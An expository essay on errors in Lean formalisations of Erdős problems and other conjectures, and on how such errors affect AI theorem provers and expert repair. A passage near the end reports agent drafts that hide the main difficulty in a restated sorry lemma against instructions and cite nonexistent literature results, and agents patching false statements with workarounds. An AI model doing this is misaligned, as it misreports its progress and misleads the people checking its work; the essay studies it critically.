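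Each of these counterexamples is elementary, and a good prover might find them faster than a person. But it takes some knowledge of what Erdős was after to decide that they are accidents and that the interesting question is the one left after removing them. The older literature can help. Erdős (1953) states at the start of *Arithmetical Properties of Polynomials* that the coefficients of every polynomial in the paper have no common factor and that the leading coefficient is positive. The May version added the condition on the leading coefficient. This makes no difference to the question, because f(n) and −f(n) have the same divisors, but one has to know that the convention exists before one can judge whether it matters.

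### Errors in the source

Problems also change as people repeat them. Erdős Problem 918 concerns infinite graphs and uses ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂, the three smallest infinite sizes. The *chromatic number* of a graph is the fewest colours with which one can colour its vertices so that no two joined vertices match. The problem asks for a graph with ℵ₂ vertices and chromatic number ℵ₂ in which every subgraph on ℵ₁ vertices has a small chromatic number. An internal draft of the Lean statement had an equals sign where it needed an inequality:

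```
(G.induce W).chromaticCardinal = ℵ₀      -- wrong
(G.induce W).chromaticCardinal ≤ ℵ₀      -- right
```

Here `G.induce W` is the *induced* subgraph on W, meaning the vertices in W with all the edges between them. With the equals sign, no such graph can exist. If any ℵ₁ vertices are coloured with ℵ₀ colours, some colour must cover ℵ₁ of them, since ℵ₀ smaller groups would not add up to ℵ₁. No edges run between vertices of that colour, so the subgraph on them needs only one colour, not ℵ₀.

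The draft was not a careless translation, since Erdős had published the problem in two different forms. His 1968 paper with András Hajnal includes the "≤" and specifies induced subgraphs. His 1969 paper omits the "≤" and, like Bloom's catalogue, has only "subgraph". The mismatch came to light after AlphaProof found a trivial solution to the induced version of the draft and visitors to Bloom's site found one for ordinary subgraphs. Somebody had to look up the 1968 paper to settle which version Erdős and Hajnal meant, because skill in Lean or graph theory could not have settled it.

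The only error that *Formal Conjectures* puts down to the mathematics of the source is in Erdős Problem 728. The problem concerns whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b both larger than εn for some small ε, such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!. It asks how far a + b can exceed n. With those conditions abbreviated to dots, the formal versions are:

```
-- before
∀ ε > 0, ∀ C > 0, ∃ a b n, … ∧ a + b > n + C * log n

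-- after
∀ᶠ ε in 𝓝[>] 0, ∀ C > 0, ∀ C' > C, ∃ a b n,
  … ∧ a + b > n + C * log n ∧ a + b < n + C' * log n
```

For any ε below 1, the first version has an easy solution with a = b = n. Both n!·(a + b − n)! and a!·b! then equal n!·n!, so the divisibility holds automatically, and a + b exceeds n by n, which is more than C log n once n is large. The second version restricts ε to small values and adds an upper limit, so a + b can exceed n only by an amount comparable to log n. This rules out the easy solutions for large n and leaves a nontrivial problem.

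The wording also affected who got credit for what, as Sothanaphan (2026) recounts in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*. On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had produced from an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof was valid, but the problem on Bloom's website was vague, and it was unclear whether Barreto's version was the intended one. Participants in the site's forum agreed to count the proof as a partial result. Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version the forum had identified as the real problem. It could, and by 6 January Aristotle had produced a formal proof of that version too.

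Between the two proofs, people decided what the question was but added no mathematics to the argument. Deciding this took about a day and turned a partial result into what Sothanaphan describes as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by AI on its own. Erdős died in 1996, so nobody could ask him what he meant. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* says only that the result "appears to answer the question in the spirit it was intended".

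### How other classifications compare

Most other classifications take the prose as given and look only for errors in the translation. In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish 28 kinds of error, a classification they developed by reviewing about 2,000 mismatched pairs of prose and Lean. It divides translation errors much more finely, but none of its three main groups covers errors in the prose itself.

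The two systems also define "semantic error" differently. In *Formal Conjectures* it is a misunderstanding of Lean, such as forgetting that 3 − 5 = 0 for natural numbers. Wang and colleagues call that an implementation error, and use "semantic error" for one that changes the mathematics, such as swapped quantifiers. Their third group covers wrong conditions and ranges, and would probably include the growth bound that fails at n = 0. The two systems' percentages therefore can't be compared category by category. The error frequencies in the *FormalRx* dataset also depend on how the team generated them, because an AI model deliberately inserted most of the 52,521 labelled errors into correct statements.

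Many misrepresentation errors have little to do with Lean or AI. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) bases its list of errors partly on a 2008 analysis of 604,000 faulty translations into logic by students. The students replaced "if P then Q" with "P and Q", reversed implications, and added or dropped negations. Misrepresentation errors also occur in easy mathematics. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 unprovable statements in a widely used benchmark of competition problems, due to errors such as missing brackets and wrong Mathlib functions. It also found problems whose formal goal was simpler than the original.

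In *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025), two Lean experts examined 100 statements written by AI models and separated cases where the model misunderstood the prose from cases where it understood the prose but got the Lean wrong. This distinction could help someone writing a correction decide whether to explain the mathematics more clearly or fix the code. It is hard to apply, though, because the experts have to infer what the model understood from what it wrote. For example, if a problem contains "if and only if" and the Lean has only one direction, the model may have misread the problem or made a mistake in writing the Lean.

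*FormaTheoria* (2026) has the closest match to the three levels. It describes AI agents that build Lean theories from the research literature, with the classification of finite simple groups as a long-term goal. It separates defects in the source from incorrect translations, and divides the defects into those in a definition or theorem and those in a proof. It also lists a problem missing from the other systems. Two texts may define the same object in equivalent ways, and an agent may translate both faithfully, but Lean does not automatically treat the results as the same object. Somebody has to prove that they are equivalent before a theorem about one applies to the other. Neither definition is a misformalisation, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time will find nothing wrong. *Formal Conjectures* probably has no such category because its problems mostly stand alone.

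### What the 291 corrections measure

The counts cover only errors that people caught and fixed, so they don't show how often each kind occurs. Dividing 291 by 7,559 gives about 4%, which isn't an error rate because it leaves out every error that nobody has found, and one statement can contain several. Problem 274 needed two rounds of repair, and it is not clear from the published table how such cases are counted.

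The proportions of each kind of error presumably also depend on the subject. More than half of the statements are in number theory or combinatorics, where variables are usually natural numbers and overlooking the zero case can make a statement wrong. Different mistakes arise in geometry and analysis.

The table counts errors in handwritten and AI-assisted statements together, so it doesn't show which errors are typical of AI systems. People wrote the early statements by hand, while most recent contributors use AI tools. Separate figures would be more useful for overseeing AI-written statements, since a model may make fewer mistakes with Lean's conventions than a mathematician new to Lean and still get the mathematics wrong.

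Some cases could go in more than one category. For Erdős Problem 128, Bloom's site had "subgraph" where the problem needed "induced subgraph". *Formal Conjectures* files this under implicit conventions because the problem is trivial otherwise and an expert would know what was meant. But a 1993 paper by Erdős explicitly has "induced subgraph", so *Formal Conjectures* concedes that this could also be called a reporting error. Only 23 errors are at the underspecified level and 16 at the source level, so moving a handful of cases would change those shares considerably. The finding that most of the corrected errors (252 of 291) arose in translation is much less sensitive to such changes.

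The most serious bias comes from how people find the errors. AI provers regularly try to prove or disprove the statements in the repository, and an unexpectedly easy result prompts someone to recheck the statement. This works well for errors that make a problem trivial or impossible, as almost all the examples above do. The bracket in Problem 1054 makes the answer an immediate no, and a = b = n settles Problem 728. An error that turns one hard problem into another produces no such signal. Errors in the source may be especially likely to go unnoticed, since the code agrees with the prose and a reviewer has little reason to check a paper from 1968. The true share of source errors could well be higher than 5%.

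## What a wrong statement does to the search for a proof

If nobody notices a misformalisation, the agent tries to prove it just as it would a correct statement. The result depends less on the kind of slip than on how the formal statement F relates logically to the intended claim I. Forgetting a condition among the hypotheses makes F stronger than I, and the agent may never finish searching for a proof. Forgetting the same condition in the conclusion makes F weaker than I, and the agent may find a proof in seconds.

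### Stronger, weaker or different

Someone who wants to know whether I is true can draw these conclusions from a result about F:

| Relation | A proof of F | A disproof of F |
|---|---|---|
| F and I are equivalent | proves I | disproves I |
| F is stronger than I | proves I | leaves I open |
| F is weaker than I | leaves I open | disproves I |
| Neither implies the other | leaves I open | leaves I open |

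("Stronger" and "weaker" refer to implications that somebody can see from the meaning of the two statements, for the reason that came up with Loreaux's joke.)

Buzzard's flawed version of Fermat's Last Theorem belongs in the second row. Because it is false, an agent can at best disprove it, which would not settle Fermat's claim.

If F is too strong but true, the error does not harm the result, but it can make the search much harder. Suppose someone wants only the case n = 3 of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a proof of a few pages, and the formal statement covers every n above 2. A proof of F would settle the case n = 3, but the agent would have to prove the full theorem, which took Claude 13 million lines, and most agents would stall.

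If F is too weak, a proof of it is a false success, but a disproof of it also disproves I and is a stronger result than a disproof of I alone. One of the nine results of AlphaProof Nexus was a disproof of this kind, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), which introduces a benchmark of 68 open Erdős problems. For Problem 26, the agent disproved a weaker variant posed by another mathematician, Tenenbaum, and so also settled Erdős's own question.

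### Statements that are too easy

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. To show how little a successful check can mean, Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a bad version of it for even numbers from 6 upwards and odd primes. In Lean it amounts to this:

```
∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 6 → Even n → ∃ p q : ℕ,
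  p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ q ≠ 2 ∧ (p + q) - n = 0     -- wrong
  p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ q ≠ 2 ∧ p + q = n           -- right
```

The two conditions at the end are equivalent on paper but not in Lean, where subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0. For example, (3 + 3) − 20 is 0 instead of −14, so the pair 3, 3 satisfies the wrong condition for n = 20. That condition holds whenever p + q is at most n. Since 3 + 3 = 6 and n is never below 6, this one pair works for every n, and the theorem reduces to 6 ≤ n.

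Karazoupis submitted the proof to a checker called Comparator Live, and all six kernel checks accepted it. A separate calculation with ordinary subtraction tested the pair 3, 3 on 999,998 even targets. The pair was wrong for 999,997 of them, every target except the number 6. More kernels would not have helped, because the theorem is true as written.

Reversing the subtraction would not have helped either. The condition n − (p + q) = 0 holds whenever p + q is at least n, and a large enough pair always exists because there are infinitely many primes. Each condition is trivial to satisfy on its own, but together they force p + q = n, which is Goldbach's conjecture again. Karazoupis built this flaw on purpose, so it does not show how often such flaws occur by accident.

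A small oversight in formalising Erdős Problem 7 could make the statement trivial. A *covering system* is a finite list of remainder conditions such that every whole number meets at least one of them. For example, every whole number leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2, 0 by 3, 1 by 4, 5 by 6, or 7 by 12. The divisors 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 are the *moduli* of this system. Problem 7 is whether there is a covering system whose moduli are all different, odd and greater than 1. Adamczewski and Bloom list it as open in August 2026.

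Suppose a formalisation left out the condition that each modulus be greater than 1. Since 1 is odd and every whole number leaves remainder 0 when divided by 1, a covering system with the single modulus 1 would settle the formal question. A prover could then appear to solve a famous open problem in a line or two of Lean.

The benchmark's one-line summary of Problem 7 includes "odd and greater than 1" but omits the condition that the moduli must differ. Without that condition, the problem has another trivial answer, because every whole number leaves remainder 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3. Specialists take the condition for granted in this problem, but whoever formalises it in Lean has to write it down.

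ryantuck (2026), in *[Example] Apply AI review to Erdos problem 7*, describes having Claude review a Lean file for this problem and then revise it. A human reviewer thought the extra pass was worthwhile because it had corrected a lot. ryantuck also recalls an earlier experiment in which Claude Haiku, a smaller model, had to formalise 80 problems from a single prompt. All 80 files it produced compiled, but their content was trivial. A prover could have a very high success rate on files like these without proving the intended statements.

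The agent's answer can change what F means. *Formal Conjectures* gives the example `1 / 2 * 2 = sorry`, where the agent has to supply the right-hand side. Lean infers the type of the numbers from both sides of the equation, so the answer is 1 if the agent supplies a rational number but 0 if it supplies a natural number, because division of natural numbers rounds 1/2 down to 0. Both answers have valid proofs. The repository now fixes the answer's type in a separate definition before the agent fills it in.

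### A hypothesis that the proof never uses

An extra hypothesis makes F weaker than I, so a proof of F normally does not prove I. But if the proof never uses the hypothesis, as with Aristotle's proof for Erdős Problem 124, someone can delete it from the statement, run the checker again (perhaps after removing a line that names it), and obtain a proof of I.

Problem 124 starts from a list of different number bases d₁, …, dᵣ, all at least 3, with

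1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

The question is whether, for a list of bases that meets the condition, every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of numbers, at most one for each base, whose digits in that base are all 0 or 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 just meet the condition, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Aristotle proved that the answer is yes for every such list.

Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* also includes a harder version alongside the solved one, from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li. In this version, the number for each base d must also be a multiple of dᵏ, for some fixed k of at least 1, so its last k digits in base d are all 0. The bases must have no common factor, because otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor. The easier version avoids this problem because the number 1 is always available.

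In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, on the Lean community's Zulip chat, Nguyễn (2025) asked whether the result was a big deal. Buzzard replied that somebody who cares about Erdős problems first had to confirm the statement. Bloom confirmed that Erdős had asked the easier question in two problem collections from 1997. He put the solution on the level of a competition problem and thought it had no bearing on the harder version. Erdős might have meant the harder version in 1997 and miswritten it, though Bloom called this pure speculation. If so, the proof correctly answers the printed question but not the one Erdős had in mind.

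Even when the Lean contains no error, solving a statement may not solve the whole problem. Nexus proved or disproved nine statements from seven Erdős problems, but by Adamczewski and Bloom's count it unambiguously resolved only four of the problems. The third part of Problem 12 is still open, and Nexus settled only a variant of Problem 138.

### An audit of 100 statements

*Formal Conjectures* gives some idea of how common each outcome is. It includes a fixed sample, FC100SolvedSet1, of 100 statements drawn at random from those that are not open problems. Half are research results that have a proof on paper. The rest are textbook results, general supporting facts and test lemmas (simple facts that must be provable if a definition is right).

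After releasing the sample, the team audited all 100 statements, using corrections already made in the repository, manual checks and language models. They found 14 that were unfaithful:

- 7 had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the originals;
- 4 were unprovable as stated;
- 3 were weaker than the intended claim, and at most 2 of these had a trivial shortcut.

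The seven shifted statements hardly matter for a benchmark, which only has to measure how good a prover is. They may matter to a mathematician who wants to use the result, because a shifted statement can be as hard to prove as the intended one without implying it. The team calls 14% a lower bound because the audit may have missed some errors.

### Why a stall is weak evidence

The audit can be used to check how reliably a long, unsuccessful search indicates that something is wrong with the statement.

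A development version of AlphaProof Nexus proved 66 of the 100 statements and failed on 34. The four unprovable statements must be among those 34, so a failed search raises the chance that a randomly chosen statement is unprovable from 4% to 4/34, or about 12%. The other 30 failures were, as far as the audit could tell, provable statements whose proofs Nexus didn't find.

In general, if a share u of the statements is unprovable and a prover solves a share s, the unprovable share among its failures is

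u / (1 − s).

With u = 0.04, the results in *Formal Conjectures* give these figures:

| Prover | Proved | Unprovable share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one answer without tools | 22.2% | 5.1% |
| AlphaProof, longer search | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, development version | 66% | 11.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 with Lean tools | 68% | 12.5% |
| A perfect prover | 96% | 100% |

So a stall is better evidence of a bad statement when the prover usually succeeds on statements of that kind. It usually fails on open problems. Nexus solved 9 of the 353 Erdős statements and failed on the other 344. If, for illustration, 4% of the 353 were unprovable too, that would be about 14 statements, or 4.1% of the failures, so a failed search would barely raise the odds that a statement was unprovable.

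The second figure is only an illustration because the 4% comes from a different set of statements, many of them simple test lemmas. Open problems may well be harder to state correctly. Even for statements like those in the sample, finding 4 bad ones in 100 is compatible with an underlying rate of about 1% to 10%. The argument holds for any rate in this range, because when a prover fails on nearly everything, experts can't tell from its failures which statements are bad.

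Repeated runs on the same statement also suggest that a search can stall when nothing is wrong with the statement. Adamczewski and Bloom gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra one attempt at each of their 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300. It resolved two, and the other 66 attempts reached the limit. In further attempts, with varying budgets and set-ups, the same model proved each of Problems 548 and 571 in one of three tries. The unsuccessful tries had stalled on correct statements that had a proof.

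A search can fail for other reasons even when the formal statement is faithful. A model may find a correct argument that relies on standard results missing from Mathlib, then use up its budget formalising them in Lean. A conjecture could also in principle be *independent* of Lean's axioms, meaning that neither it nor its negation has a proof, so no budget would be large enough.

### What a disproof adds

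A disproof of F is a proof of its negation, and the kernel checks it like any other proof. It establishes that F is false, which no number of failed searches can do. It may also contain a counterexample that points to the mistake. For example, if a disproof of a formalised version of Fermat's Last Theorem uses a = b = c = 0, the formalisation is missing the condition that a, b and c are positive.

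If mathematicians already have a proof of I on paper, a disproof of F shows that the formal statement is unfaithful, unless the paper proof is wrong. If the problem is open, the conjecture itself may be false. GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős Problem 1, a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It also disproved Problem 74 in all six attempts, the cheapest of which cost $47, although Erdős and two colleagues had expected the opposite answer. A quick disproof therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the formal statement is wrong. Somebody has to read the disproof to see whether it depends on an accident in the wording or answers the question.

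Sometimes the reading shows that the wording was ambiguous. The first part of Problem 741 concerns a set A of whole numbers for which the sums of two members have positive density. It asks whether A can be split into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density. Nexus found a disproof if "density" means the exact limiting share of the whole numbers. It found a proof if the word means *upper density*, which measures the largest share that keeps recurring and exists even when there is no limit. With lower density the question is still open, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the wording changed to "upper density" only after Nexus's first result exposed the ambiguity.

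However, the absence of a disproof is no reassurance. AlphaProof found no disproofs in ten runs on the 100 audited statements with 1,000 search simulations per statement, or in ten more with 16,000, although four of the statements were unprovable. AlphaProof is a fairly small model, and these runs left out the mode in which it trains on variants of a problem, so a stronger system might have found some. But inside Nexus, AlphaProof typically has only 400 simulations for each gap in a draft, so when it returns a failure message, the statement in that gap could easily be false.

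### What stalled drafts look like

A stalled agent usually leaves a draft, which an expert might read in the hope of finding the fault. If F is false, every draft that compiles must contain at least one gap that nobody can fill. A good draft would break the problem into small claims that a person or a prover could test one by one to find the false one.

Tsoukalas and colleagues took a random sample of the Erdős problems that Nexus's full-featured agent had failed to solve, and examined the highest-rated drafts. The agent had frequently put the whole difficulty into a single lemma that restated the target in slightly different words and ended in `sorry`. The rest of the draft might be flawless Lean, but it only showed that the target follows from a statement very similar to it. The prompt forbids using one `sorry` for a goal that takes several steps of reasoning, but the team found that such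 instructions did not prevent the behaviour.

In several other drafts, the gaps were lemmas that the agent described as established results from the literature. The team found that these results did not exist. Such gaps are more misleading than a restated target because they make the draft look nearly finished. If the only gaps seem to be known theorems that Mathlib lacks, the obvious next step is to formalise those theorems, and nobody has much reason to reread the statement.

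These drafts ranked highest, even though the model that ranks them has instructions to accept gaps in routine steps and to penalise a gap where the main idea should be.

Both patterns can occur whether F is false or just very hard, so an expert can't tell from them which it is. She can check whether a cited theorem exists, and she can ask a prover to disprove the lemma that contains the main difficulty. If that lemma is equivalent to F, a disproof shows that F is false too. If the lemma is stronger than F, a disproof may only mean that the agent chose a bad route.

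## How an expert's correction restarts a stalled proof

When a proof stalls, it is rarely clear whether the theorem is false or just hard to prove. An expert can sometimes find out by checking the definitions the theorem depends on. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from a project in which AI agents translated a logic textbook into Lean. The proof search stalled because an agent had left a condition out of one rule.

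### The missing condition

The textbook, by Jean Gallier, presents systems of rules for deriving logical claims. The claims are *sequents*, written Γ → Δ, where Γ and Δ are lists of formulas. A sequent is *valid* if at least one formula in Δ is true whenever all those in Γ are. One of the rules introduces "for all":

```
from       Γ → Δ, A[y/x]
conclude   Γ → Δ, ∀x A
```

Here A[y/x] is the formula A with y in place of x. Mathematicians often reason this way when they prove something about every number by taking an arbitrary number y and proving it for y. But if the argument has already assumed something about y, then y isn't arbitrary and the general claim doesn't follow. The rule therefore requires that y not occur free in the rule's conclusion, where "free" means outside the reach of a quantifier such as ∀y. Logicians call y the *eigenvariable* of the step and this requirement the *eigenvariable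 condition*.

Without the condition, the rule can derive a false sequent from a valid one. If A is "x is even", for example, the rule turns the valid sequent "y is even → y is even" into "y is even → every number is even", which is false for y = 2. The condition forbids this step because y is still free on the left.

The rule also requires that y not become bound when it replaces x. Let A be ∀y (x = y). Replacing x with y gives ∀y (y = y), which is always true, but ∀x A means that any two things are equal. The eigenvariable condition doesn't prevent this inference, since y is not free in the conclusion.

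Gallier's long definition of the rules ends with the eigenvariable condition, which the agent's first Lean version left out. Lean accepted that version because it accepts any well-formed definition. The project's early checks also missed the error, although the example with even numbers takes only one step.

The trouble showed up in a later theorem about every possible derivation. One normally proves such a theorem by showing that each rule preserves the property in question, but the agent kept failing on the cases that came from the "for all" rule. If the property is validity, for example, such a case has no proof, because the faulty rule can lead from a valid sequent to an invalid one. The agent could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. An expert traced the theorem's dependencies back to the rule and added what was missing. The results that depended on the rule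 then had to be proved again.

### What the project needed from people

The finished project covers 341 definitions, theorems, examples and other items from the book, in 4,076 Lean declarations and about 85,000 lines of code. It builds everything from scratch, without Mathlib. The agents ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. Feng and colleagues report that 86% of the theorems and lemmas have a proof, but they count only 81 of 145 as fully machine-verified, perhaps because the others rely on something that still contains `sorry`.

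Experts spent about six person-months on the project. They wrote 190,000 tokens of feedback across more than 600 tracked issues, and they themselves rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. The feedback averages about 300 tokens, or a couple of hundred words, per issue, so a typical correction was short. That average doesn't include the rewriting or the time spent finding each fault.

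Many of the failures that needed a person came from *standing assumptions*, which a textbook states once and then relies on for pages. In chapter 3, for example, an ordinary sentence restricts which logical connectives the rest of the section uses. An agent that reads only the passage around a theorem misses this restriction, so its formal version of the theorem can't be proved. Nobody discovers this until an agent attempts the proof. The error can be far from the proof it blocks, because a single lemma in that chapter depends on 79 Lean declarations from 11 different items in the book.

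Other statements were *vacuous*, meaning they had drifted so far from the book that unintended objects satisfied them. In some, the Lean version required only that an object with a certain property exist, where the book gives a particular object. For example, a theorem that a certain procedure finds a proof might become a theorem that a proof exists. This makes later lemmas easier to prove, so no search stalls and nobody is warned of the error.

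Agents also tended to work around false statements they inherited, because rewriting them properly took more effort. With the faulty rule, for example, an agent could have added to the stuck theorem the hypothesis that the derivation respects the eigenvariable condition. The result would be true, but every later theorem about derivations, and the lemmas in between, would need the same hypothesis. In the actual project, such chains of workarounds grew until the experts had to undo all of them.

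### From the symptom to the source

Repairing a fault like the one in the "for all" rule takes five steps: notice that something is wrong, locate the fault, correct it at the source, propagate the correction, and prove the affected results again.

Faults in a formalisation are hard to notice because most stalls have other causes. An expert has reason to reread a rule if an agent keeps failing on cases from it. If the agent fails in a different place each time, the theorem may simply be hard. In the textbook project, agents could also report that a theorem looked false. If several did, the system tried to prove the theorem's negation. If it found a counterexample, it sent the theorem for a review of its meaning instead of back to the prover.

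Asking what the stuck goal lacks helps to locate the fault. In the "for all" case, the agent needs to know that y is arbitrary, but nothing available to it provides that fact. A logician knows that the rule itself should provide it, and can compare the Lean rule with the one in the book. This takes some knowledge of logic and Lean, though probably not much of either once the search has narrowed to one rule.

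The correction belongs in the rule, not in the theorem that exposed the error. Changing the rule changes the theorem's meaning but not its text, so a reviewer who compares the old and new versions of the theorem will see no difference.

Correcting the rule can make some proofs easier and others harder. In Lean, the corrected rule takes an extra input, a proof that y is not free in the conclusion. A proof that takes derivations apart can now use this fact without proving it, which is why the stuck case becomes provable. A proof that builds derivations, such as the proof that every valid sequent has a derivation, must establish the fact each time it uses the rule. The old version of that proof stops compiling, and the compiler's errors show where it needs work.

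Agents can do much of the re-proving, so a short correction from an expert can achieve a lot. In the textbook project, experts often rewrote a statement substantially and sent it back through the automated process. Before accepting a result, a review compared the current Lean with the book, with the formal plan made from the book, and with the agent's first version. If a later review showed that an earlier approval was wrong, the project undid everything that depended on it. Correcting a fault takes more work the longer it survives, as LeanMarathon's developers found when their accurate diagnosis came too late.

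### Proofs of the wrong question

An expert may also need to make a correction when the proof has not stalled. For Erdős Problems 125 and 741(i), AlphaProof Nexus had already found valid proofs, and the difficulty was the word "density".

Problem 125 is the question about A + B from the input file shown earlier, where A is the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and B is the corresponding set for base 4. Nexus first took "density" to mean *natural density*, the limit of the share of numbers up to N that belong to the set as N grows. Many sets have no such limit. For example, the share of numbers that begin with the digit 1 is about 1/9 up to 999 and about 5/9 up to 1,999, and it keeps swinging between these values. This set therefore has no natural density, even though it always contains at least about a ninth of the numbers up to N.

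A set can have positive lower density without having a natural density, so a "no" to the question about natural density could leave open whether A + B has positive lower density. After the wording changed to "lower density", Nexus proved that the lower density of A + B is zero. This also settles the version with natural density, because a set's natural density, when it exists, equals its lower density.

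The correction to Problem 741(i) also amounted to one word, and Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the agent could still resolve both questions afterwards. This was partly luck, because the agent could have stalled on Problem 741(i) if the correction had been "lower density", as it was for Problem 125.

Problem 57 on Ben Green's list is whether two spaces of functions on an Abelian group (a set with a well-behaved addition) are the same. Nexus solved it for real-valued functions. Green then told the team that he had meant complex-valued functions, and Nexus could not immediately prove that version.

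Green's clarification fixed what the result should be about, but this time the proof also needed a candidate counterexample, which supplied a large part of the argument. Numerical calculations suggested one on the group of remainders modulo 3, together with a *separating functional*, a linear function that can take a value on one space that it can't take on the other. The team wrote a new Lean statement that this candidate disproves the conjecture, and Nexus proved it.

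### A correct definition makes a proof possible

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that edits, checks and summarises in a simple loop. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent settled eight of 236 targets marked as open in Formal Conjectures. Two of the eight, Conjectures 100 and 314 from the list *Written on the Wall II*, needed their statements repaired first.

Conjecture 100 is an inequality for every connected graph G:

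α(G) ≤ ⌈(L + D/2) / 2⌉

α(G) is the size of the largest set of vertices with no edges between them, and L is the size of the largest such set among the neighbours of a single vertex. The brackets mean rounding up. D is the square root of the sum of the squared degrees in the *complement* of G, the graph that joins exactly those pairs of vertices that G does not. The original Lean statement used the degrees in G itself.

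A star with one central vertex joined to five outer ones shows that the original version is false. Both α(G) and L are 5. The degrees in G are 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so D is √30 (about 5.48) and the right-hand side rounds up to 4, so the inequality fails. In the complement, the centre has degree 0 and each outer vertex has degree 4. This makes D √80 (about 8.94), and the right-hand side rounds up to 5, so the inequality just holds.

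No amount of computing could have proved the original version. Moalla and colleagues report the repair but not what h1 did before it, so the agent may have stalled or found a counterexample like this star. They do report that h1's short disproofs revealed several other faulty statements.

Conjecture 314 used the wrong measure of *induced paths*, which are paths whose vertices have no other edges between them. The repaired version covers connected, triangle-free graphs with at least two vertices and no induced path on more than four vertices. h1 proved that, in any such graph, all minimal sets of vertices that contain a neighbour of every vertex have the same size.

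A repair may only give the agent a correct problem that it can't solve. Moalla and colleagues also corrected Conjecture 160, but it is not among the eight that h1 settled. A version of the Poincaré conjecture for smooth four-dimensional spaces is not among them either. Its Lean statement had omitted the *Hausdorff* condition, which requires that any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. Mathematicians normally include this condition in the definition of a manifold. Without it, the statement also covered non-Hausdorff spaces, which made it false, and h1 had a short disproof. Adding the condition rules out that disproof and leaves the agent with the intended conjecture.

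Sometimes a proof stalls even though an expert would find no mistake in the definitions. Moalla and colleagues also ran h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the corrected version of Problem 125. All 16 attempts ended because Lean timed out, although Nexus had already proved the statement.

### A continuing dialogue

In all these cases people stepped in at particular moments, but *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer collaboration to formalise a recent paper on Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, which bound the integral of a product of functions. One of the paper's two authors worked with a Lean expert and an agent based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.5. They produced over 8,000 lines of Lean in less than two weeks of intermittent work. The agent introduced about 70 definitions, lemmas and theorems of its own.

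The experts and the agent worked from a *blueprint*, a document that lists the definitions and intermediate lemmas and shows which depend on which. When an agent tried to prove a large theorem directly, it often chose an awkward formulation and got stuck. The blueprint broke the theorem into small steps, and the experts could guide the agent by editing the blueprint or writing hints. The agent also revised the blueprint, for example when an attempt in Lean showed that a step lacked an assumption.

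At one point the agent failed completely on a step because of type conversions, not the mathematics. Lean has separate types for real numbers and nonnegative real numbers, so even a real number known to be nonnegative must be converted before it can be used as the second type. The standard conversion turns every negative number into 0, so the user has to prove that it didn't change the number. Proofs on paper don't mention any of this. After the workflow was revised to handle the conversions in advance, the agent completed the proof.

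The proof stalled even though the theorem was sound. The revision may have changed the form of some lemmas, but it did not change what the project set out to prove. Liu and colleagues print the main theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof because the experts were still simplifying the full code.

### Statement hints, proof hints and "autonomous" results

These interventions affect the result in different ways:

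| Case | Before the intervention | What people supplied | Kind of hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic textbook | Stalled | A missing side condition | Statement |
| Erdős 125 and 741(i) | Proved another reading | The meaning of "density" | Statement |
| Green 57, real-valued | Proved an unintended variant | The intended domain | Statement |
| Green 57, complex-valued | Found no immediate proof | A candidate counterexample | Proof |
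| Conjectures 100 and 314 | Not reported | Corrected definitions | Statement |
| Brascamp–Lieb, number types | Stalled | A better route | Proof |

The distinction depends on which statement is the target. Editing a lemma in a blueprint changes a formal statement, but if the final theorem and its definitions stay the same, the edit is advice on how to prove that theorem. In the logic textbook, every lemma is supposed to match the book, so each lemma is itself a target.

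A proof hint can't make the final result false, because the kernel checks the finished proof regardless of who gave the hint. But a statement hint changes the statement that the kernel checks the proof against. If the expert is wrong, the agent may go on to prove the wrong thing, this time with a person's endorsement. To trust the theorem, readers therefore need a record of the old statement, the new one and the reason for the change, but they don't need a record of proof hints.

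Credit for a solution depends on what the expert supplied. If an expert replaces "density" with "lower density" and the agent then finds the whole argument, it seems fair to say that the agent proved the theorem autonomously, though not that it worked out alone what Erdős's problem was. If an expert supplies the key counterexample, the formal proof may be the agent's own work, but the solution is shared. Tsoukalas and colleagues roughly follow this distinction. They count Problems 125 and 741(i) among those their agent resolved autonomously, but write that it "helped resolve" Green's problem.

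A hint about how to state a problem can also contain a hint about how to prove it. The final Lean statement for Green's problem named the group and the functional, so anyone who read only that file and its machine-written proof would not see the work that went into finding them.

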